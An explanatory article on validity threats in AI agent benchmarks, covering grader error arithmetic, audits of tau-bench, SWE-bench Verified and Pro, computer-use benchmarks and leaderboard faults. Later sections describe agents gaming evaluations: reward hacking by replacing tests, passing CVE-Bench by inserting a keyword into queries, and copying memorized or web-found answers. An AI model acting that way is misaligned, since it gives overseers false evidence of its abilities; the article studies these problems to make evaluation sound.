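# Validity threats in AI agent evaluation: when a benchmark result does not support a capability or safety claim

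## What an agent benchmark measures and what its score is used to claim

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI agents, together with a method for scoring the results. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools (such as a web search, a code interpreter or a company's booking system) and reading what they return. Agent benchmarks cover software repair, web browsing, cybersecurity, customer service and other areas. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment.

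A benchmark score summarizes how an agent performed on particular runs of particular tasks. People usually cite it to support a broader claim: that the agent can do a job, that it can't do something dangerous, that it will do the job reliably, or that a company can safely deploy it to customers. A validity threat is any reason the broader claim might be false even though the arithmetic is correct. Some threats come from faults in the tasks or the scoring. Others arise even when the benchmark has no faults, because someone uses the score to draw a conclusion about different conditions or a different question.

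### One airline booking, from request to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service in two settings, an online shop and an airline. The airline setting is the running example below because it is small enough to follow in detail and several research teams have since analyzed it closely. The airline setting has 50 tasks, a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and 13 tools, six of which change the database.

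In Task 0, a second language model plays a customer, Mia Li, following a written instruction that the agent never sees. Li wants the cheapest one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m., with at most one stop. She has three bags and wants no insurance. She would like to pay with both her travel certificates, but if the airline accepts only one, she wants to use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. She volunteers none of this, so the agent has to ask for the details it needs.

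The agent in the published run was gpt-4o, the best performer of the twelve models in the paper, running in a simple scaffold (the prompts, tools and control loop around the model). The model received the airline's policy document as its standing instructions, and at each turn it either wrote to the customer or called a tool, up to a limit of 30 actions. The policy allows one certificate per reservation, bases the number of free bags on membership tier and cabin class, and requires the agent to list the details of any database change and get an explicit yes before making it.

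The agent asks for Li's user ID and her trip details, then looks up her profile. She is a gold member with certificates for $100 and $250. The agent finds two direct flights, leaving at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., and she turns both down. It then finds four one-stop routes through Atlanta, drops the two that leave at 7 a.m., and offers two evening departures, at $255 and $261. She chooses the cheaper one and asks to use both certificates. The agent explains the rule and proposes using $250 from the larger certificate and charging $5 to her card. She agrees, the agent calls the booking tool, and the customer model ends the conversation.

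The full sequence of messages, tool calls and results is the run's trajectory, and its stored record is the log. The software that runs the agent on the tasks, records what happens and calls the grader is the harness. The grader is whatever procedure turns a finished run into a verdict. In τ-bench it is a comparison: the final database has to be identical to the one that a human annotator's reference booking would have produced. Some tasks also require certain strings in the agent's messages, such as a refund amount. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

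r = r_action × r_output

Task 0 has no required strings, so the score depends only on the database. The run scores 1 because the flights, cabin, passenger, payment split, baggage (three bags, none paid for) and lack of insurance all match the expected values.

The agent never asked Li how many bags she had. It listed three free bags, the full allowance for a gold member in economy, and she said the booking looked right. Her hidden instruction happened to say three. The grader checks only the final entry, so an agent that assumes correctly gets the same point as one that asks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, writing that a reward of 1 "might be a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a successful episode, since an agent could make a change without the confirmation that the policy demands.

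The benchmark's main score is the average reward over all tasks, with at least three runs of each. gpt-4o scored 35.2% on the airline tasks. The paper also introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecoms setting in which the simulated customer can also call tools, much as in real technical support.

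### Validity belongs to an interpretation

On these 50 tasks, gpt-4o scored 35.2%. Anyone who concludes from this that it can handle about a third of an airline's customer requests is interpreting the score and has to defend that interpretation.

Psychologists worked through this problem in the 1950s. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence than this correlation, because X might measure academic ambition instead. The investigator therefore checks whether X agrees with other measures of anxiety, and whether it is unrelated to social class and career aims, as it should be if ambition has nothing to do with it. Cronbach and Meehl called this construct validation, a construct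 being an attribute that a test score supposedly reflects, such as anxiety, "reasoning" or "rule-following". The two checks are now called convergent and discriminant validity, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts them to 56 AI benchmarks.

Forty years later, Messick wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is "not a property of the test" but of the meaning of its scores. The testing profession's Standards, quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021), similarly define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. We therefore can't say whether τ-bench is valid without first specifying what for. The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure. An evaluator writes down, as an argument, every inference and assumption that leads from the test-taker's responses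 to the conclusion and its use, then checks whether each one is plausible.

Yao and colleagues ran an experiment that fits this way of thinking well. They deleted the policy document from the agent's prompt. If the scores reflect an ability to follow company rules, they ought to drop. On the airline tasks gpt-4o fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. In the shop it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that most of its successes there came from using the tools in a common-sense way. So the same agent, graded in the same way, yields decent evidence of rule-following in one setting and very little in the other. (Even the airline result is a bit ambiguous. The policy also explains how the database and procedures work, so part of the drop may reflect missing background knowledge.)

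In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature to find out how often benchmark makers defend an interpretation of their scores. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 and coded each one against a fixed list of questions.

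About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", so only around 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that the field broadly agrees on. Some 53% offered evidence of construct validity, though even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better could count. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

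The percentages are approximate, because a second reviewer independently coded only 46 of the papers and agreement was moderate (.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and it covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks, so it is better evidence about the field's general practices than about how often agent benchmarks in particular are flawed.

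### Two conditions on a verdict

For agent benchmarks, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reduce the argument to two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent did in fact complete the task. Laid end to end:

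ability ⇔ task completed ⇔ grader reports success

When both equivalences hold, the verdict shows whether the agent has the ability. Each equivalence can fail in either direction, which gives four kinds of error.

| Condition | What goes wrong | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task validity | The agent completes the task without the ability | Too high | An agent that does nothing passes a task whose correct result is an unchanged database |
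| Task validity | The agent has the ability but cannot complete the task | Too low | A website's rate limit blocks a web-browsing agent |
| Outcome validity | The grader reports success on an uncompleted task | Too high | A faulty code fix passes unit tests that miss an edge case |
| Outcome validity | The grader reports failure on a completed task | Too low | A correct answer arrives in a format that the grader does not accept |

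Messick described how scores on ordinary exams can be too low or too high because of something the exam isn't meant to measure. A test of subject knowledge that requires a lot of reading lowers the scores of poor readers who know the subject, and pupils score higher when they already know a reading passage well.

The airline tasks can both overstate and understate an agent's ability, so readers can't treat their scores as a floor or a ceiling. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passes 38% of the tasks, more than gpt-4o, because the agent is supposed to refuse some requests. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks, of a kind that can cause an agent that behaved correctly to fail. Zhu and colleagues also checked ten popular agent benchmarks against their criteria and found flaws in task validity in seven and in outcome validity in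 seven.

Taken literally, "if and only if" is too strict. It implies that an agent either has an ability or lacks it, but an agent might complete Task 0 in two runs out of three. The conditions still work well for finding faults in a benchmark, but they are less helpful for interpreting a score once those faults are gone.

### From the score to the job

Even if every verdict is correct, claims about an agent depend on further inferences. Kirgis and colleagues describe these as a chain: from the score to the agent's capability, from capability to usefulness in practice, and from capability to safe deployment. Internal validity concerns the first inference, whether the score reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to test. It requires both task validity and outcome validity. External validity concerns the second, whether that ability carries over to the setting where someone wants to use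 the agent.

The airline benchmark shows how the second link can fail while the first holds. Real customers will try to talk an agent into breaking company policy, but only some of τ-bench's simulated customers are told to push for an exception. Kirgis and colleagues counted 13 such tasks among the 25 they judged sound. At an airline whose customers push for exceptions more often, an agent could do worse than its score suggests, even if every task and verdict in the benchmark is sound.

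Safety claims need separate evidence because a capable agent can still cause harm. An agent may book flights very well but occasionally cancel the wrong customer's trip. Measuring the quality of its bookings does not show how often that happens.

Which link a problem threatens depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues describe a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may process, that stops an agent partway through a cyberattack exercise. If the benchmark is supposed to measure a general capacity for cyberattacks, the cap distorts the measurement, which is a failure of internal validity. If it is supposed to measure this model in this scaffold on this budget, the measurement is fine, and the open question is one of external validity, whether the result would hold for an attacker with more money.

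### Four kinds of claim

Most conclusions that people draw from agent benchmarks take one of four forms, which differ in both subject and logic.

- A capability claim holds that the agent can do something. It needs the agent to succeed at least once, by genuine means.
- An inability claim holds that the agent cannot do something, often as an argument that it is not dangerous. It needs the agent to fail every time, even when skilled people make their best effort to get a success out of it.
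- A reliability claim holds that the agent does something dependably. It needs success nearly always, across repeated attempts and ordinary changes of conditions.
- A safety claim holds that harm in use will be rare enough or mild enough. It needs evidence about how often the agent does damage and how bad the damage is.

If the passes behind gpt-4o's 35.2% score were genuine, the score directly supports the capability claim that gpt-4o can complete some airline requests, because it completed some in the test.

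The failures don't support an equally strong claim of inability, because they came from one scaffold and a handful of attempts. The scaffold matters because, in Yao and colleagues' comparison in the shop setting, the leading models consistently did better with their built-in function calling than when they had to write out their actions as text. The number of attempts matters too. Bean and colleagues cite experiments by Phuong and colleagues in which the best scores came from improbable outputs, which supports the claim that the models could do the tasks but undercuts the claim that they could do them reliably, since they were unlikely to do well on any given try.

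Agents with an average score of 35.2% can differ greatly in reliability. One might solve the same 18 or so tasks every time and never solve the rest, while another might solve any task about one time in three. An airline could give the first agent the requests it handles and keep the others for staff, but it would have little use for the second. For safety claims, the average provides almost no information about damage, because a failed run that left every booking untouched and one that cancelled somebody's trip both count as 0.

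An inflated score weakens both capability and reliability claims, because the successes they rest on may not have required the ability in question. It does little harm to an inability claim, though it makes the agent look more dangerous than it is.

A deflated score weakens a claim that an agent can't do something, but not a claim that it can. If an agent passes despite broken tools and an awkward scaffold, the capability claim stands, and probably understates what the agent can do. But an inability claim rests entirely on failures, and any failure that had some other cause weakens it. This problem is usually called under-elicitation, meaning that the test conditions kept the score below the agent's real ability. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Some models refused the task outright and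 others stopped engaging without explanation, and the scoring counted both as failures. The institute's researchers found the refusals by reading the logs. Someone with only the pass rates might have concluded that the models lacked the skill to carry out a cyberattack.

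## When the grader's verdict is wrong

Any kind of grader can pass a run in which the agent did not complete the task (a false pass) or fail a run in which it did (a false fail). Both errors break outcome validity.

How much the grader's wrong verdicts matter depends on its sensitivity and specificity, two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of completed tasks that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of uncompleted tasks that it fails. A perfect grader scores 1 on both.

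### What errors do to a score

Suppose an agent truly completes a share p of its tasks. Some of its passes are completed tasks that the grader recognizes, which make up p × sensitivity of all runs. The rest are uncompleted tasks that the grader lets through, which make up (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Adding them gives the score that people see:

observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

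A grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 passes 95% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones. With this grader, an agent that completes 20% of its tasks scores 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.27, and one that completes 50% scores 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.525. The weaker agent gains 7 points and the stronger one only 2.5, because the weaker agent has more failed runs for the grader to pass by mistake. About 8 in every 27 of the weaker agent's passes are false.

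At high success rates, the grader's errors lower the measured score instead of raising it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true success rate at which the errors cancel out as (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is about 67% for this grader. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks scores only 86.5%. The same grader can therefore overstate the success rate of an early generation of agents and understate that of a later one.

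The formula also rearranges into a straight line:

observed = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity)

The slope here is 0.85, so the true 30-point gap between the 20% agent and the 50% agent appears as 25.5 points. If the grader makes errors at the same rates for every agent, every gap shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same.

A grader's error rates often differ between agents, which can reverse their ranking. Suppose agent A completes 50% of its tasks and agent B 45%, but the grader tends to miss correct answers in A's wording. It passes 80% of A's successes and 95% of B's (sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.95). If it also passes 10% of each agent's failures (a specificity of 0.90), A scores 45% and B about 48%.

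*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which judging errors reversed the ranking of two models. Two judging models graded answers from two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known correct answers. Measured against those answers, Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points. The judges put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points because both were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen's. These were exam questions, not agent tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

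### How each kind of grader errs

Zhu and colleagues turned their two validity conditions into a set of concrete checks called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They started with 78 benchmarks that had appeared in the model announcements of eight large AI companies between January 2024 and March 2025 or had won academic awards, and narrowed these to 17 agent benchmarks. They based the checklist on what those 17 did well, faults reported by other researchers, and standard practice in software testing. They then scored ten of the benchmarks, with one point for each check passed, and ran experiments to measure how much each fault they found changed the benchmark's scores. Eight of the ten came with no acknowledgement of their weaknesses.

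The checks for graders differ by type, because each type has its own ways of going wrong.

String matching compares the agent's answer with a reference text. If the whole string has to match, a correct answer in different words fails. If the answer only has to contain the reference, "not X" passes when the correct answer is X, and so does a list of every possible answer. An agent could pass one of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks this way by dumping the entire database into the chat. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, the matching ignores irrelevant extra content, and a judging model accepts an empty reply when the right answer is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that these flaws inflate WebArena results by 1.4% to 5.2%.

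Unit tests run the agent's code on cases that a programmer chose in advance. They produce false passes when the cases omit something important, and false fails when the cases require a detail that the task didn't specify. Zhu and colleagues cite an audit by Yu and colleagues, who found that wrong fixes could pass on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and that about a quarter of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

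Fuzz tests run the agent's code and a reference program on the same randomly generated inputs and compare the outputs. They can miss errors if the inputs vary too little. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its inputs but never the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Code that would break on another shape therefore passed, and Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Fuzz tests can also miss errors if the inputs are poorly chosen. For example, if a function should turn every negative number into zero, testing it only on negative numbers can't distinguish correct code from code that always returns zero.

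State checks compare the final condition of a database, file system or website with an expected one. They mark correct work as failed when a task has several acceptable end states and the grader accepts only one, or when the grader checks the wrong place. OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, located results on live web pages by their position in the page's code. Redesigns and other changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, lowering the leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 points.

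CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, had a state check that was too easy to satisfy. In one attack, the agent tells a database to pause if a guess about its contents is true, then times the reply. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, SLEEP, without checking that the database had executed it, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. A second attack required making the website contact a forbidden server, but the agent could reach that server directly, which added about 10 points. Applying the checklist reduced the benchmark's overestimate by 33 points in all.

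A judging model reads the run or the answer and decides whether it succeeded. It can recognize a correct answer in unexpected words, which no string match can do, but nobody can predict its mistakes by reading its code, so someone has to compare its verdicts with people's. Raw agreement isn't enough, because if 90% of runs fail, a judge that marks every run as a failure agrees with people 90% of the time. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so the share across the field could well be lower.

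### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Each task in SWE-bench comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that developers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some are tests that the original fix made pass, and the others check that nothing else broke. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these tasks, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

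By early 2026, progress on the 500 problems had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the problems, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs per problem. Another team rechecked every flaw that an engineer flagged.

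OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems reviewed. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow, enforcing one particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, they were too wide, checking for features that the description left out. The other 5.1% had assorted flaws.

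One narrow case comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue asks for type information in diagrams. The original fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, so a working solution without a function of that name crashes before the tests begin. One wide case comes from the mathematics library SymPy. The original change fixed three issues in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

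OpenAI picked these problems because a strong model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 138 audited problems, or about 16% of the full 500. The other 362 were not audited. If no model could pass those 82, scores would top out near 84%, not far above where they had stalled.

But some models could pass flawed problems because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over as many as 15 turns, to see what they remembered. For some tasks, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix, Claude Opus 4.5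 quoted word for word a comment from the changed code, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the description and the fix from the task's ID alone.

Contamination of this kind can raise scores on any public benchmark, but it is especially damaging when the tests are narrow, because an agent that remembers the official fix passes where one that works out its own fix fails. The grader's sensitivity then depends on what each model was trained on, so rankings can flip. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of longer and more realistic tasks.

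On the replacement's 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too and published the findings in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and studying the models' attempts, and a researcher decided whether it was broken. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

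Some of the broken tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, which tend to make good work fail. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose insufficient testing as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it for 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 percentage points to a model's score. A model that scores 80.3% therefore got at least 10 of those points from tasks whose verdicts OpenAI doesn't trust. The real figure could be higher, since the reviewers looked only at the tasks that the filter had flagged.

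### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

A patch can pass every test even though no project would accept it. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied how often this happens. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, the latest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

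The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them, so code review is evidently noisy. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even so, the maintainers' rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the grader's, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

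How many of these count as false passes depends on the claim. The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code, and the grader was wrong to pass those. They rejected others for quality problems that the tests did not cover, such as long-winded code that ignored the project's conventions. A patch of this second kind still supports the claim that the agent can resolve an issue, but not the claim that it produces work a project would use.

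METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

METR does not call this a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review, and better prompting might fix many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance looks robust to methodological choices, since it appeared in all three projects. METR also found that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this difference disappeared when it counted only the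 models that were the best of their time.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This may differ from OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct work because OpenAI looked specifically at problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR's patches were a handful left over from a pilot and a later check. One in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as about 18%.

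### Failed runs on websites and desktops

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a much more systematic audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In each run, an agent operated a website, a business application or a desktop through its screen. Two judging models from different companies reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of those on which they agreed.

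An estimated 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task and the grader rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible as it stood, which is a fault in the task, not the grader.

| Benchmark | Fail verdicts checked | Task done, grader rejected it | Task impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
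| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The differences mostly follow from how each benchmark grades. WebArena's answer matching failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. OSWorld's state checks did not recognize valid alternative solutions. WorkArena checks specific records and fields in a business application, and the reviewers found no errors in its grading. Each benchmark's rate is rough, though, because there were only 23 to 57 runs per benchmark.

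The overall rate is also less certain than its interval suggests, because the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 runs that everybody reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the human groups. Those runs include every hard case, so some disagreement was inevitable. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit provides no information about false passes and can't show whether these benchmarks understate agents' abilities on balance.

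### Runs that the grader never scored

Unlike the graders discussed so far, the one in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) often had not examined the run at all.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publicly compares many agents on the same benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks. HAL tested nine models on these tasks with two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and the general-purpose Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. Taken at face value, this gap suggests that a general-purpose agent does much worse on specialized work.

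τ-bench computes a reward only when a conversation formally ends. That happens when the agent hands the customer over to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist sent one closing message and quit. Unless it had already handed the customer over, the run usually ended there, because the simulated customer did not answer that message with the stop signal. In those runs the grader never compared the databases, and the harness stored a reward of 0. Tool-Calling's runs reached the grader 98% of the time and Generalist's only 51% of the time.

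Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and graded the missing runs by the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which turned the 13-point gap into a tie. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no change to the database, which an agent can pass by leaving it unchanged. On tasks that do require a change, Generalist's success rate still rose from 28% to 33%, and in all 23 newly passed runs the agent had made the required change.

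The two scaffolds tie when the nine models are pooled. Individually, seven of the nine still did somewhat better in Tool-Calling after proper grading, down from eight before, though most of the remaining gaps are too small for the data to confirm. Proper grading reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among all 27 runs of the two scaffolds.

Liu found other faults in HAL's records. The software that logged model calls recorded some of them twice, which exactly doubled the reported tokens in 70 of 134 runs and left 46 correct. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. In 68% of the 2,334 airline records, the list of the agent's actions also contained actions by the grader, which replays the reference solution in the same environment to compare databases. In 58 records the agent had called no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. Anyone checking those runs by hand could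 easily conclude that the agent had solved the task and the grader had made a mistake.

Regrading old runs with new software caused problems on the leaderboard for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. One release changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 older runs, 77 verdicts flipped, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and two models swapped places. In the telecom setting, the regrading command failed to recognize the format of four files and rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. The scores for those files dropped by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings about individual calls but no error, and reported the scores as usual.

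HAL's maintainers confirmed all three faults in their leaderboard within five weeks and added notices to the site, but the published numbers have not changed. Liu audited only two leaderboards, so nobody knows how common such faults are. Both were carefully maintained, however, and Liu could find the errors only because the operators had published the underlying records.

### How to catch wrong verdicts

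The most direct check is to read a random sample of runs, taking some from the passes and some from the fails. Let a be the share of sampled passes that turn out to be wrong, and b the share of sampled fails that turn out to be wrong. Then:

corrected score = observed × (1 − a) + (1 − observed) × b

Evaluators need to check samples of both failures and passes. Suppose a computer-use agent scores 40%, and 10.7% of its failures were really successes, as in the audit by Dong and colleagues. Correcting those failures would add 6.4 points to the score. But if 16% of its passes were false, correcting them would subtract the same 6.4 points, and an evaluator who had read only the failures would report an improvement that doesn't exist.

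The values of a and b belong to one agent and can't be reused for another, even if the grader treats the two alike. With the grader from the worked example, 30% of the passes are false for the agent that completes 20% of its tasks, but under 10% are false for the agent that completes half. Sensitivity and specificity travel better, as they don't depend on the success rate. Lee and colleagues recommend estimating them from a set of responses that people have labeled, then solving the earlier formula for p:

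p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed score of 0.27, this gives 0.17 / 0.85 = 0.20, which is the true score. Rogan and Gladen devised the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues calculate that it needs about 200 labeled examples to bring the uncertainty interval below 10 points when the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and the observed score is 30%.

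Correcting for grader error can also make a comparison less accurate if the grader's sensitivity and specificity differ between agents. When Fiedler applied a single shared correction to both models in the biology comparison, one judge's false deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33. Each agent therefore needs some labeled runs, at least enough to check whether the grader's error rates are similar across agents.

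Labelers need to see what happened. When Dong and colleagues took the screenshots away from their two judging models, one model caught 8 wrongly failed runs instead of 14, and the other caught 6 instead of 10.

Reading through runs is slow, so several teams use software to decide where people should look first. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a model-based checker re-examined 814 computer-use runs and contradicted the benchmark's verdict on 81 of them. *AgentSuite* looks for mismatches between a task's instructions, tools, expected answer and scoring rules. These methods are good at finding faults but can't replace the random sample, because a checker that shares the grader's blind spots will miss the same errors.

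Benchmark makers can also test a grader before any agent runs by giving it attempts they already know are good or bad. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this with existing benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they submitted the correct patch, an empty patch, and the correct patch with one of its added lines removed. For τ²-bench, they took an agent's run and deleted its last change to the database. Whenever a grader's verdict differed from the expected one, a person decided which was wrong, since removing a line sometimes does no harm. The researchers found defects in the official graders of six benchmarks this way.

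None of this would necessarily reveal that the grader had skipped half the runs. To show this, Liu proposes reporting the share of runs that reached the grader alongside every score, and counting ungraded runs separately instead of as failures. HAL's entry for the Generalist scaffold would then have read "30%, with 51% of runs graded".

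## When an agent passes without the ability being tested

A grader can reach the right verdict on a run that provides no evidence of the ability under test. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug for a benchmark, and it finds the project's own fix online and submits it. The tests should pass because the bug is gone. Outcome validity holds but task validity fails, because the benchmark was meant to test whether the agent can write a fix, and the agent has only shown that it can find one.

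An agent can pass without the ability being tested in four main ways. Doing nothing may be enough to pass the task (trivial success). The underlying model may have memorized the answer in training. The agent may look up the answer during the run. Or it may use reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the task's designers did not intend to reward, such as replacing the tests. Researchers often call looking up the answer reward hacking too, since designers don't intend to reward that either.

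Reward hacking overlaps with grader error. An agent that replaces the tests passes with unfinished work, which also violates outcome validity. But a grader that is accurate on every run without tampering can still fail when an agent tampers with it, so checking its verdicts on those runs won't reveal the problem.

### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench's airline tasks, and it scored 38%, slightly more than gpt-4o. It earned that score on requests that call for a refusal. In one of them, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. A competent agent would look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and refuse. Refusing changes nothing, so the expected final database is the same as the starting one, and the task doesn't require the agent's replies to contain any particular text. The do-nothing agent therefore gets the full reward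 without reading the request or the policy.

That is true of 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) but only 6% of the shop tasks. In a separate check of the shop setting, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found 5 such tasks out of 115 (about 4%).

The do-nothing agent compares even better with ordinary agents on the stricter measure, pass^k. It behaves identically every time, so its pass^k stays at 38% for any k. An ordinary agent passes some tasks on one attempt and fails them on the next, so its pass^k falls as k grows.

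Agents can still fail the 19 tasks that require no action. If gpt-4o had passed all of them on every run, it would have scored at least 38%. It scored less, so it must have failed some, most likely by making a change that the policy forbids. The refusal tasks can reveal when an agent gives in to customers, but they can't distinguish an agent that checked the rules from one that did nothing.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) addresses this problem by pairing each task in which the agent should refuse with a twin that differs in exactly one respect and in which the agent should act. In the airline example, the twin might be the same request from the same customer, but for a refundable ticket. An agent that always refuses or always acts therefore fails one task in every pair.

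### Answers from memory and from the web

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's answers reach the model. It can happen in training, as OpenAI found when models reproduced official SWE-bench Verified fixes from memory. Memorized answers are hard to spot in a log because the agent can write the right answer without doing anything unusual.

An agent with web access can also find answers during the run, even if the benchmark came out after the model did. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of this contamination. In the mildest, search results include web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or the question's ID. In the next, the agent finds context that narrows down the possible answers. In the worst, a page contains both the question and its answer, so the agent only has to copy the answer.

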